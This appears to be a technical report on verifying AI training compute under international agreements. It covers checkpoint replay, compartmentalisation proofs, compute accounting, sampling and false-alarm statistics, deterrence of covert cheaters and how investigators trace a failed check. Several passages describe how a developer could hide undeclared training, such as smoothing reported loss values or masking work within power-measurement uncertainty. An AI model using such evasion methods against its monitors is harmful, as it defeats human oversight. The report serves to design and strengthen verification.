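None of these methods is ready for use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the main unsolved problems for replay. In the meantime, a verification regime could store the programs securely and re-examine them when methods improve. This might deter violations that take years to produce a benefit.

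### When the verifier sees only inputs and outputs

Developers have good reason not to let a foreign inspector read their code. A trusted cluster could instead run the verifier's tests on the code and report only yes or no. One test could check whether a program changes the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also relies on a trusted cluster.

The verifier learns less if the prover also controls the replay machine. It sees hashes of the inputs and outputs, their sizes and perhaps how long the calculation took. If the hashes match, the verifier knows that some program turned this input into this output, but can't tell which model the program used or whether it was training.

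With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could also show that the calculation followed agreed rules. Researchers generally consider this impractical for the largest models, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes that. The proof may also cover a different calculation from the one originally run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a standardised version of a model's calculation, and warns that the proof is not evidence that an earlier run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic took place.

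*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to limit what can leave the cluster. A device controlled by the verifier records hashes of all the encrypted traffic. From time to time, the prover has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. In information theory, an output that the calculation gave probability p contains

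−log₂ p

bits of unexplained information. A token with a predicted probability of 50% leaves one bit unexplained, while one with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.014 bits. The less information is unexplained, the less room there is to send out the results of undeclared work. The work itself could still go on inside the cluster.

### Compartmentalisation

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a way to rule out large training runs without reading the program. A workload is compartmentalised if its traffic can be divided into separate tasks, each of which stays within three limits:

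size of input ≤ a, size of output ≤ b, computation ≤ c.

Every task has to start from the same fixed model and code. The prover must show that the task's input, together with that model and code, is enough to reproduce its output. An ordinary answer from a language model should pass, because it depends only on the model and the user's text.

The idea is plausible because a prompt is much smaller than the data a server needs to continue training a large model. A million-token prompt takes up about 2 megabytes, at two bytes per token. To continue training a trillion-parameter model, a server needs the weights and, if it uses Adam, two running averages for each weight. At two bytes per number, that is 6 terabytes, three million times the size of the prompt. A task with an input limit of a few megabytes could not load all this, and it could not retain it from an earlier task either.

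Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it. They also argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing such training, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. This claim covers every possible training method, including those not yet invented. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which could narrow the gap between training and inference.

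The right limits are also uncertain. Limits high enough to allow inputs such as video and very long documents would leave more room for training. The argument does not cover small training runs or fine-tuning, which need less data and computation than frontier training. Generating answers for reinforcement learning would normally pass, because each answer is a separate inference task.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that would restrict traffic without replay. The design would divide the GPUs into small groups, cap how much data each group can exchange with the outside, and send incoming requests to groups at random. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPUs. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI model, and the company has not built the system or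 had anyone try to defeat it. The company concedes that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models and entirely new training methods.

### Chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation

Compute accounting is meant to reveal any work the chips did besides the declared workloads. Suppose the cluster in the hypothetical case was active for 40 days, but the declared run of 10^25 FLOP should have taken 29 days at 40% utilisation.

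The verifier first needs the number of chip-hours. In this case, 10,000 chips ran for 960 hours each, for a total of 9.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, and using cameras and tamper-evident enclosures to detect interference. Cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour.

The chip's peak speed depends on the number format. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an Nvidia A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A manufacturer could also misstate the speed, perhaps to help a prover in the same country. The verifier can compare the chip with known models or, for a more precise answer, take a sample apart and scan its circuits.

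Utilisation is the hardest to establish. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. The verifier can look at the utilisation similar workloads have achieved or model the calculation in detail, but considerable uncertainty may remain.

The unexplained share of the work is

1 − C / (N × T × F × U)

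where C is the declared computation, N the number of chips, T the time, F the peak speed and U the utilisation. At peak speed, the hypothetical cluster could have performed 3.46 × 10^25 FLOP in 40 days. At 40% utilisation, it performed 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared run accounts for 10^25 FLOP of this, so about 28% is unexplained. But if the utilisation was only 29%, the declared run accounts for everything.

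Much of this difference could come from repeated operations. Training computes a model's output (the forward pass), then works backwards through the layers to find the gradients (the backward pass). The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), which includes the repeats.

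The forward pass takes about a third of the computation in a training step, so repeating all of it adds a third more operations. The declared run would then need 1.33 × 10^25 operations on the hardware. Over 40 days, its MFU would be 29% and its HFU 39%. Someone who confused the two measures would wrongly accuse the developer of hiding more than a quarter of its work.

### Three ways to balance the accounts

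Baker and colleagues describe three ways of comparing declared work with total use. The simplest assumes that the developer ran its workloads efficiently. The verifier calculates

accounted chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU).

At an MFU of 40%, the hypothetical run accounts for 6.9 million of the 9.6 million chip-hours. The verifier should assume a high MFU to prevent the developer from gaining hidden capacity through better engineering. If it assumed 50%, the unexplained share would rise to 42%, even though the cluster had not changed.

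Alternatively, the verifier can estimate the operations from physical measurements. If P is the chips' power draw and e is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy, the total is

∫ P(t) e(t) dt.

It compares this total with the declared model operations multiplied by a permitted ratio of HFU to MFU. The strictest ratio, 1, allows no repeated operations. This suits inference, which normally repeats none, but would make training substantially less efficient.

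The weak point is e. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves, where the chip stores them and its voltage. An outside meter shows none of these. The paper therefore asks how much hidden computation the power record cannot rule out, and expresses it as a fraction β of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared format. Energy alone limits this fraction to

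h × (r₁ − r₀) / s + ΔE / (s × Cₘₐₓ).

Here h is the declared work as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity Cₘₐₓ. The highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy used by a declared operation are r₁ and r₀, and s is the lowest amount used by a hidden operation. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, such as cooling. The formula shows that more declared work can conceal more hidden work if the verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy a declared operation uses.

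The hidden work must also fit into the machine's remaining time. This gives a second limit of γ(1 − h), where γ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format. β is the smaller of the two limits, and it can be greater than 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format.

Measurements on A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16. This figure combines the values most favourable to a cheat, which may not all be possible at once, but one deceptive schedule could still hide at least 0.41. If the same fractions applied to the hypothetical cluster over 40 days, a check based on power readings alone could miss more compute than the entire declared run used. The strictest extra conditions, which include replaying the declared work at the observed clock speed and voltage, reduced β to 0.059. On the hypothetical cluster, that would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP,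 roughly half of the unexplained 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The third approach recognises the declared work by its physical signature, such as the pattern of its power use or data traffic over time. The verifier counts only chip-hours that match the expected signature. This avoids assuming a particular utilisation, but it requires a reliable reference signature. If an operator can fit the work into fewer chip-hours and keep the same signature, the remaining hours will wrongly appear accounted for.

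| Basis of the comparison | Result in the hypothetical case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of the chips | 28% unexplained at an MFU of 40%, nothing at 29% | An honest but inefficient developer fails |
| Operations estimated from sensors, here 1.38 × 10^25 | 28% unexplained with no repeats allowed, about 4% if the developer may repeat every forward pass | The energy per operation is uncertain |
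| Physical signatures | 28% unexplained if only 29 days match, nothing if all 40 do | Different work may produce the same signature |

A verifier checking training should not combine the strictest assumptions of the first two approaches. Efficient training usually repeats some operations, so a developer may be unable to satisfy both.

An operator whose data centre has several types of servers may also misreport which server ran each workload. Baker and colleagues give an example in which one server can perform 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B in a given time, and another can do the reverse. If the operator claims to have run each workload on the server that is slower for it, the reported work may appear to fill the servers' time even though they could have done more. The verifier should therefore check whether another allocation would have finished the same work sooner.

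### Was the cluster inefficient, or did it do undeclared work?

The length of each segment is a good first check. Each segment of the hypothetical run takes about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation, but about 58 minutes at 29%. If independent records, such as Shavit's snapshots of the chips' memory, show 42-minute segments and 11 days of interruptions, the developer has to explain the interruptions. If they show that every segment took 58 minutes, the training was slow throughout or shared the chips with something else.

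Power readings can help check a developer's claims about interruptions, because chips waiting for repairs draw much less power than working chips. If the chips drew nearly full power for 11 days, the developer can't claim that they were idle, though they may have been repeating lost training steps.

Hardware failures could explain part of the gap. At the per-chip failure rate of the Meta run mentioned earlier, the hypothetical cluster would have about 216 failures in 40 days. If each failure destroyed half a segment of work on average, the cluster would spend about three days repeating lost work, plus restart time. The developer's failure logs should show these failures, and its maintenance records should show repairs on the same dates.

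Slow segments are harder to check. The verifier can time the same segment on the trusted cluster, but 100 chips lose less time waiting for one another than 10,000 do, so the result may be too optimistic. A better test would be to rerun some segments on the developer's own cluster, with inspectors present and no other work running. If they still take 58 minutes, that supports the developer's claim of inefficiency, but if they take 42, the developer has to explain why they were slower before. Small variations are normal. According to Baker and colleagues, Meta's training speed for its Llama 3 models varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

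They also suggest that the verifier could help an inefficient developer reach the expected utilisation. Training at an MFU of around 50% is already common, so the possible improvement is limited. Such technical help would reduce false alarms, but rival states may be reluctant to offer it. Compensation could make it more acceptable.

Traffic records can provide separate evidence, since a useful hidden workload needs data and must produce output. Unexplained transfers in or out of the cluster would strengthen the suspicion. Their absence would be reassuring only if the taps covered every connection and the operator could not store the results inside the cluster.

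Some uncertainty will probably remain, so a regime has to decide how much it can accept. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the standard that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The missing 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP is less than half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But three gaps of this size would exceed it, so a verifier can't judge each 40-day period on its own.

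### The European Commission's two estimates

The same uncertainty affects domestic rules. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute. According to a trade-press report, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may use either approach, but the estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

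A hardware-based estimate starts from the use of the chips. The usual calculation multiplies their number, the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation. An architecture-based estimate starts from the operations that the model requires. For a standard language model in which every token uses all the parameters, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

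The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. If the hypothetical model has 167 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, training took about 10^25 FLOP.

| | Hardware-based | Architecture-based |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Chips, running time, peak speed, utilisation | Model design, parameters, training tokens |
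| Likely errors | Wrong utilisation, or other work on the same chips | Wrong token count, or a formula that does not fit the model |
| Repeated operations | Included if the utilisation figure is HFU | Not included in the usual formula |
| Hypothetical case | 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP, if the utilisation was 40% for 40 days | 10^25 FLOP |

*Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the EU rules, explains that such estimates are hard to apply to complex architectures and calls for standard methods. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a formula that counts every parameter gives a figure that is far too high.

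With a 30% margin, whether the two estimates agree can depend on which one the developer reports. If the developer reports the architecture-based estimate of 10^25 FLOP, the margin extends up to 1.3 × 10^25, and the hardware-based estimate of 1.38 × 10^25 falls outside it. If the developer reports the hardware-based estimate instead, the margin extends down to 0.97 × 10^25, and the architecture-based estimate falls inside it. The margin also matters near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

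An auditor could ask for both estimates, but their agreement would mean little if the developer had derived one from the other. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations a model requires by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. If the developer uses this utilisation in the hardware-based formula, the result is just the architecture-based estimate again. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if the utilisation comes from separate measurements.

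Developers must document how they made their estimate, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the guidelines, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those records could show whether the utilisation figure was an independent measurement. But a 30% margin is too wide to detect hidden work. On a declared run of 10^25 FLOP, it amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is most of the gap in the hypothetical case.

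## How much does one failed check or one clean audit prove?

A verifier examines only part of a run, and honest developers sometimes fail its checks. What an audit proves therefore depends on how likely it was to find a violation and how often honest developers would fail it.

### The chance of finding a false segment

If a share q of the segments is false, n independent samples are all genuine with probability (1 − q)^n. As with random challenges to network records, the chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

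1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1% of the segments in the hypothetical run are false, sampling 50 segments has about a 39% chance of finding at least one of them, and sampling 300 has about a 95% chance.

If all 50 samples in an audit are clean, the same formula lets the verifier say with 95% confidence that less than 5.8% of the segments are false. With 300 clean samples, the bound falls to 1%. In the hypothetical run, 5.8% is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice Shavit's figure for training GPT-3.

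These figures assume that the prover can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. They also assume independent draws, so the verifier could replay the same segment twice. A real audit would choose different segments, which raises the probabilities slightly, to 40% and 97%. The assumption most likely to fail is that the check recognises every false segment. If it recognises only half of them, a 300-sample audit succeeds 78% of the time.

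A small share q can also have a large effect on the model. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing paid fine-tuning, points out that falsifying one step changes all the later weights, even though that step may be the only one that fails the replay, as with a chip error. If one segment in 1,000 is false, an audit of 50 segments has a 5% chance of finding it.

Replaying 50 segments would occupy the trusted cluster of 100 chips for 145 days, and replaying 300 would take almost two and a half years. Shorter segments reduce this time, because the number of samples needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on their length. If training were divided into 10,000 segments instead of 1,000, the verifier could replay 300 in 87 days, although the prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Shorter segments help against a prover who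 falsified a long stretch of training, but they make it harder to catch one who needs to falsify only a single step, because that step makes only one segment in 10,000 fail.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's design also samples chips, looking for at least one whose memory snapshot came from a forbidden run. In each period of Tₘ days, the verifier has to inspect at least

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))) × Tₘ / T

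chips. Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the computation in the run, a the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the prover owns and f the number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

This is the sampling formula solved for the number of samples. Finishing the run in time takes at least H/(aT) chips, so dividing by C gives the smallest share of the prover's chips that could have taken part. The factor 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. The product of the two is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, and it replaces q in the sampling formula.

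One row of Shavit's table covers a projected model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the size of the hypothetical run:

| Chips the prover owns | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

The row assumes a 90% chance of detection, one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, and H100 chips running at their full theoretical speed. At that speed, 314 chips could finish the run in a year. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, each inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, so the verifier needs 771 inspections.

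The hypothetical developer would be easier to catch, because at 40% utilisation it needs two and a half times as many chip-days. If it owned 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for the run, 24 inspections covering that month would give a 90% chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help it, since the verifier would have more time to inspect them, and Shavit puts the advantage at less than 5%.

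The guarantee doesn't cover runs that barely exceed the limit. If a rule forbids runs above H FLOP, a snapshot from the first H FLOP can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has to plan for runs half that size, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

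Several provers could also pool their chips, so that each contributed only a small share. An international verifier would then have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. Assuming one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, and it also grows as chips get faster, because a forbidden run then needs fewer of them.

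### Checking unusual steps first

Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor can save work by concentrating on steps that look unusual. Their provider reports the loss and how far the weights moved at every training step, and commits to these reports before the auditor draws any samples. The auditor scores each step by how far its change in loss and its movement of the weights are from the run's medians. The auditor then draws about 80% of the samples from the highest-scoring 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

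Suppose a run has N steps, of which k are false. The high-scoring group has h steps, of which kₕ are false, and the auditor takes s₁ samples from it and then s₂ from the remaining steps. The chance of choosing at least one false step is

1 − [C(h − kₕ, s₁) / C(h, s₁)] × [C(N − s₁ − k, s₂) / C(N − s₁, s₂)].

The first bracket is the chance that the draw from the high-scoring group misses every false step there, and the second is the same chance for the draw from the remaining steps. In one test, a run of 100 steps had five false ones, two of them among the 15 highest-scoring steps. With 12 samples, ten from that group and two from the rest, the brackets are 9.5% and 89%, so the audit misses all five false steps 8.5% of the time. Uniform sampling would need 37 samples to keep that chance below 10%.

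Xia and colleagues then measured how long complete audits took with these numbers of samples, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| False steps | Number in the high-scoring group | Samples: uniform / guided | Median time: uniform / guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four, five times | 2 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s |
| Learning rate multiplied by four, ten times | 5 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s |
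| Five updates skipped | 0 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s |

Guided sampling took 49% and 67% less time for the two false learning rates, but 38% more for the skipped updates, which did not look unusual. In the first case, it used a third of the samples but still took about half the time, partly because the auditor has to start each replay from the last checkpoint before the chosen step and sometimes has to replay the preceding interval too.

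The savings also depend on knowledge that a real auditor lacks, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of samples knowing how many steps were false and how many had high scores. A provider that knows the scoring rule can report smooth, ordinary values for its false steps. In a 200-step run with such reports, guided sampling needed 92 samples and uniform sampling needed 74. Against a determined cheat, a verifier would do better to draw a full uniform sample first and use unusual values only as a reason for extra replays.

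### How false alarms add up

If honest segments fail once in 1,000 checks, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 checks is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A verifier that runs 20 audits of 50 segments each makes 1,000 checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm across them below 5%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be under about one in 20,000.

Nobody has shown that replay can achieve this. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on matching hardware and software, without a mismatch. But a check with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 steps would produce the same result 12% of the time. They also report no false alarms in 15,000 simulated audits of honest records. Those simulations test the auditing rules, not how often real chips and disks fail.

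If the verifier's own software breaks down, their system returns "inconclusive" and doesn't count the result against the provider, whereas a record the provider fails to produce leads to rejection. This protects honest providers from false alarms when the verifier's software visibly fails, but not when the verifier's machine calculates the wrong answer without crashing.

Larger samples catch more cheats but also fail more honest developers. The following figures assume that a genuine segment fails once in 1,000 checks and that a cheat has falsified 1% of the segments.

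| Rule for failing the audit | Honest developers who fail | Cheats who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure in 50 samples | 5% | 42% |
| Any failure in 300 samples | 26% | 96% |
| Two or more failures in 300 samples | 4% | 84% |

Requiring a second failure removes most false alarms and still catches most cheats. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a defective chip or a wrong setting can make several segments of honest training fail at once.

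### What one failure means

An example shows how these error rates affect what a result means. Suppose a regime audits 10,000 provers, 1% of which are cheating. An audit fails 5% of honest provers, as in the first row of the table, and 95% of cheating ones. Detecting 95% of cheating provers with 50 samples assumes that each has falsified about 6% of its segments.

Of the 100 cheating provers, 95 fail. Of the 9,900 honest ones, 495 fail. The probability that a prover that failed was cheating is therefore

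95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

The check correctly classifies 95% of both honest and dishonest provers, but five out of six failures are false alarms because honest provers are much more common.

Suppose the verifier repeats each failed test independently. Honest provers fail again 2% of the time, perhaps because most of their first failures came from temporary errors, while cheating provers fail again 99% of the time. About 94 cheating provers and ten honest ones fail both tests, so the probability that a prover that fails twice is cheating rises to about 90%.

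The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of provers cheat, and no regime has operated long enough for anyone to measure the real rate. If 10% cheat, the probability of cheating is 68% after one failure and 99% after the repeat also fails. If 0.1% cheat, those probabilities are 2% and 48%. Two rival states could therefore agree on every technical fact about a failed check and still draw opposite conclusions, because they started with different views of how likely the prover was to cheat.

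The value of a clean audit as evidence depends just as much on assumptions. In the invented case, only five cheating provers pass, along with 9,405 honest ones, so passing lowers the probability that a prover cheated from 1% to about 0.05%. If the cheaters had falsified only 1% of their segments, 58 of them would pass, and passing would lower the probability only to 0.6%.

### Repeats that share a cause

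The repeat was so informative because it was independent. But many honest faults, such as a missing setting in the metadata or the wrong software version on the trusted cluster, would recur in every repeat.

Suppose that 20% of the honest failures in the invented case have a lasting cause of this kind. Of the 495 honest provers that failed, 99 will fail every repeat. After one repeat, the probability of cheating is 47% instead of 90%. After a second it is 48%, and more repeats don't raise it further, because the temporary errors are gone and the provers still failing include about as many honest ones as cheats.

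Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, showed that more agreement can weaken a case. In one example, witnesses at a fair police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, they pick out the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. When 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even when only one in 10,000 line-ups is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses at a fair line-up would sometimes disagree, so a long series of identical answers suggests bias.

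Unlike a line-up, replay should flag a false segment nearly every time. A verifier would therefore expect repeated failures from a cheat, but also from a lasting honest fault, and more repeats on the same machines can't distinguish the two.

Shared faults also limit what a clean audit can prove. If there is a 1% chance that a setup fault stops the check from detecting false segments, a cheat has at least a 1% chance of passing, however many segments the verifier replays. In the hypothetical run with 1% of segments false, the sampling formula gives about a one in 23,000 chance of missing all of them in 1,000 independent draws. That figure would be far too low, because the possible setup fault alone makes the chance at least one in 100.

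### What deters a covert adversary

Even an imperfect check may be enough to discourage cheating. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced the adversary that Shavit's design assumes, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. They measure a protocol by its deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that it detects an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party sends two encrypted copies of a program and the other opens one at random to check it, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10. Such an adversary may still take some risk, because it weighs the chance of being caught against the benefit of cheating.

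Xia and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let P be the probability of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss from a penalty. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

L / G > (1 − P) / P.

If ten steps of a 200-step run are sampled, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter someone from falsifying one step. The multiple falls to 3.38 for five falsified steps and 1.45 for ten. In the hypothetical run with 1% of segments false, the penalty must be about 1.5 times the gain with 50 samples, but only about a twentieth of the gain with 300.

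The condition applies to a single decision by a prover that is indifferent to risk, and it assumes that someone will enforce the penalty. A company can expect a court to collect a fine, but a state that gains a military advantage may face no penalty of comparable size. However, a prover that needs to cheat in many runs gives the verifier many chances to catch it.

Plausible technical excuses weaken deterrence because detected cheating may then go unpunished. If the verifier acts on only a share v of the cheating it detects, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, vP replaces P in the condition. If investigators accept an excuse in four cases out of five (v = 0.2), the penalty with 300 samples has to be 4.3 times the gain instead of a twentieth of it. Even with perfect detection (P = 1), it would have to be four times the gain. Beyond a certain point, finding out why checks failed therefore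 improves deterrence more than replaying more segments does.

Aumann and Lindell avoid this problem by requiring that a protocol accuse a party only if that party cheated. Replay can't meet this requirement, since honestly trained segments sometimes fail the check. A regime that adopts their model of the adversary therefore doesn't automatically provide the same guarantee against false accusations.

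According to *Calling out cheaters*, their basic model also gives an honest party that detects cheating no way to persuade a third party, such as a judge. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies this as an obstacle to using such protocols in practice. *Calling out cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its secrets, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that fear of public exposure or legal consequences is so strong that even a small chance of detection would deter cheating.

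A replay regime could publish a similar certificate, such as the committed hashes and a signed result from the trusted cluster. This would prove that the replay failed, which is useful if the prover denies it. But if the prover admits the failure and offers a technical excuse, the certificate wouldn't show whether the excuse is true.

### Does the error rate limit what an investigation can prove?

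Critics of verification that assumes covert adversaries object that one detection is enough only if an alarm means cheating. If the detector often raises false alarms, a cheater can produce anomalies that resemble ordinary errors and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing them, rather than evade the detector. On this view, the false-alarm rate limits what investigators can later attribute to deception, whatever procedure they follow.

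The objection is correct for an investigation that only repeats the same check, as the 48% ceiling in the invented case shows. But an investigation can use other evidence. One failure there leaves a 16% probability of cheating. Suppose investigators then find three pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the prover cheated as if it was honest. If these are independent, the probability rises to 96%, even though each piece is weaker evidence than the failed check, which was 19 times as likely for a cheating prover as for an honest one.

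Relying on several weaker pieces of evidence even has an advantage. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten independent weaker pieces that are equally strong together. A small doubt about the source can destroy most of the value of the strong piece but has little effect on the weaker ones. Unreliable sources still slow the work. In one example, a truthful report would multiply the odds by about 13. If the witness lies one time in six, the report multiplies them by less than four, so it takes two such reports to match one truthful report.

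The reply therefore succeeds if independent evidence exists, because that evidence can change the conclusion an investigator would draw from the first check's error rate alone. However, developers' logs, replay records and memory snapshots may all pass through the same software or staff, so a single mistake could affect all of them. Investigators who treat them as independent will be too confident.

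The error rate also determines how many failures the regime has to investigate. In the invented case, it has to investigate 590 to find 95 cheats. If it can't investigate them all properly, it will start dismissing some, and the critics' prediction will come true for practical reasons.

The more common false alarms are, the more cheating they can hide. If honest segments fail once in 1,000 checks, an audit of 300 segments should produce 0.3 failures on average. A cheat who falsified 1% of the segments would produce about 3.3, which is hard to explain as bad luck. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, the highest in *OVIG*'s tests, an honest run would average 3.3 failures and the cheat's about 6.3, so the two would be much harder to tell apart.

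When false alarms are rare, the cheat can stay hidden only by falsifying very little. Falsifying 0.1% of the segments would double the failure rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Telling those rates apart with a 5% error rate in each direction would take about 16,000 checks, 16 times the number of segments in the hypothetical run. But 0.1% of that run is only 10^22 FLOP, which is too little to conceal a large training run. That much computation could be enough to insert a backdoor, so a rule about what a model learned needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a rule about how much computation it used.

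## How can investigators find the cause of a failed check?

An audit in Cankaya's design ends early and fails outright if the data behind a challenged hash is missing or wrong. It also ends early, but leads to an investigation, if the replay doesn't reproduce the recorded output or if the verification machines disagree, which blocks the result. If the replay diverges, the metadata may be false, the setup may have a technical problem, or the workload may not be what the prover claimed. Cankaya doesn't say what the investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

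No verification body has yet had to carry out such an investigation, so the following order is inferred from how the protocols work. It starts with evidence that could disappear, continues with quick checks and ends with the most intrusive ones.

### Preserving the evidence and checking the files

Several later tests depend on preserved evidence, so the prover should suspend routine deletion and keep the files for the failed segment and its neighbours, as well as the software and logs from that time. The verifier has to keep the replayed weights, its settings and a list of the chips it used. If the trusted cluster has no permanent storage, the replayed weights disappear when someone switches it off, so the two sides could leave it running or lock an encrypted copy in the facility. Repairs should wait too, since a technician might remove the defective chip that caused the failure.

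Investigators can then check whether the cluster loaded the right files. If a file doesn't match its hash but a backup does, a disk may have damaged the file or someone may have exported the wrong version. The replay can then restart from the backup. If the file matches, it hasn't changed since the prover hashed it. Hashing the software also shows whether the verifier used the right version.

Hashing a checkpoint is quick. Arun and colleagues took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing a checkpoint of the hypothetical 167-billion-parameter model would take about five minutes.

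### Repeating the replay and completing the metadata

If the files are correct, the verifier repeats the replay on independent hardware, which takes another 2.9 days on a cluster of 100 chips. It should compare the two replays with each other as well as with the record:

- If the second replay passes, the verifier's first machine was probably at fault.
- If both fail and produce identical weights, a random error on the verifier's side is very unlikely. The two replays may still share a mistake, such as the same wrong setting.
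- If the replays also differ from each other, the verifier isn't controlling everything that affects the calculation. The cause may be the order of additions or an unsaved random seed.

The verifier can then ask for missing metadata. It should name the fields it needs, because an open request to explain the failure would let a dishonest prover choose an explanation that nobody can check. For language-model inference, Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights in the number format used, how the operator divided the work between chips, the software versions (including custom kernels) and the batch size at each pass through the model. For training, the verifier also needs the seeds, the optimizer settings and the learning-rate schedule.

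Cankaya argues that with this information, a verifier can imitate the original order of additions on a different type of chip, and has demonstrated this for inference with a 4-billion-parameter model. This would help if the original hardware were no longer available. But the program is an unoptimised proof of concept, and training a large model across thousands of chips would be much harder to imitate.

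The prover should publish a hash of its answers so that it can't change its explanation later. If the segment passes with these answers, a gap or error in the original metadata caused the failure, although the correction doesn't prove that the prover acted in good faith. If it still fails, four main explanations remain: the checkpoint was already damaged when the prover hashed it, a chip made an error during the original run, the record is false, or the segment never took place.

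### Finding the first step that differs

Suppose each segment of the hypothetical run has 1,024 training steps. The prover and the verifier have each computed the same segment and committed to a hash of the model's state after every step. They agree on the starting state but not on the final one, so there must be at least one step that they both started from the same state but finished in different states.

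They can find it by repeatedly halving the range. They first compare the state after step 512. If the hashes match, they look for the disagreement in the second half, and otherwise in the first. If the results first differ at step 700, the search goes as follows:

| Comparison | State after step | Same hash? | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
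| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Ten comparisons are enough because 2^10 = 1,024. A referee then has to recompute only step 700, starting from the state that both sides accept. On the trusted cluster this takes about four minutes, compared with 2.9 days for the whole segment.

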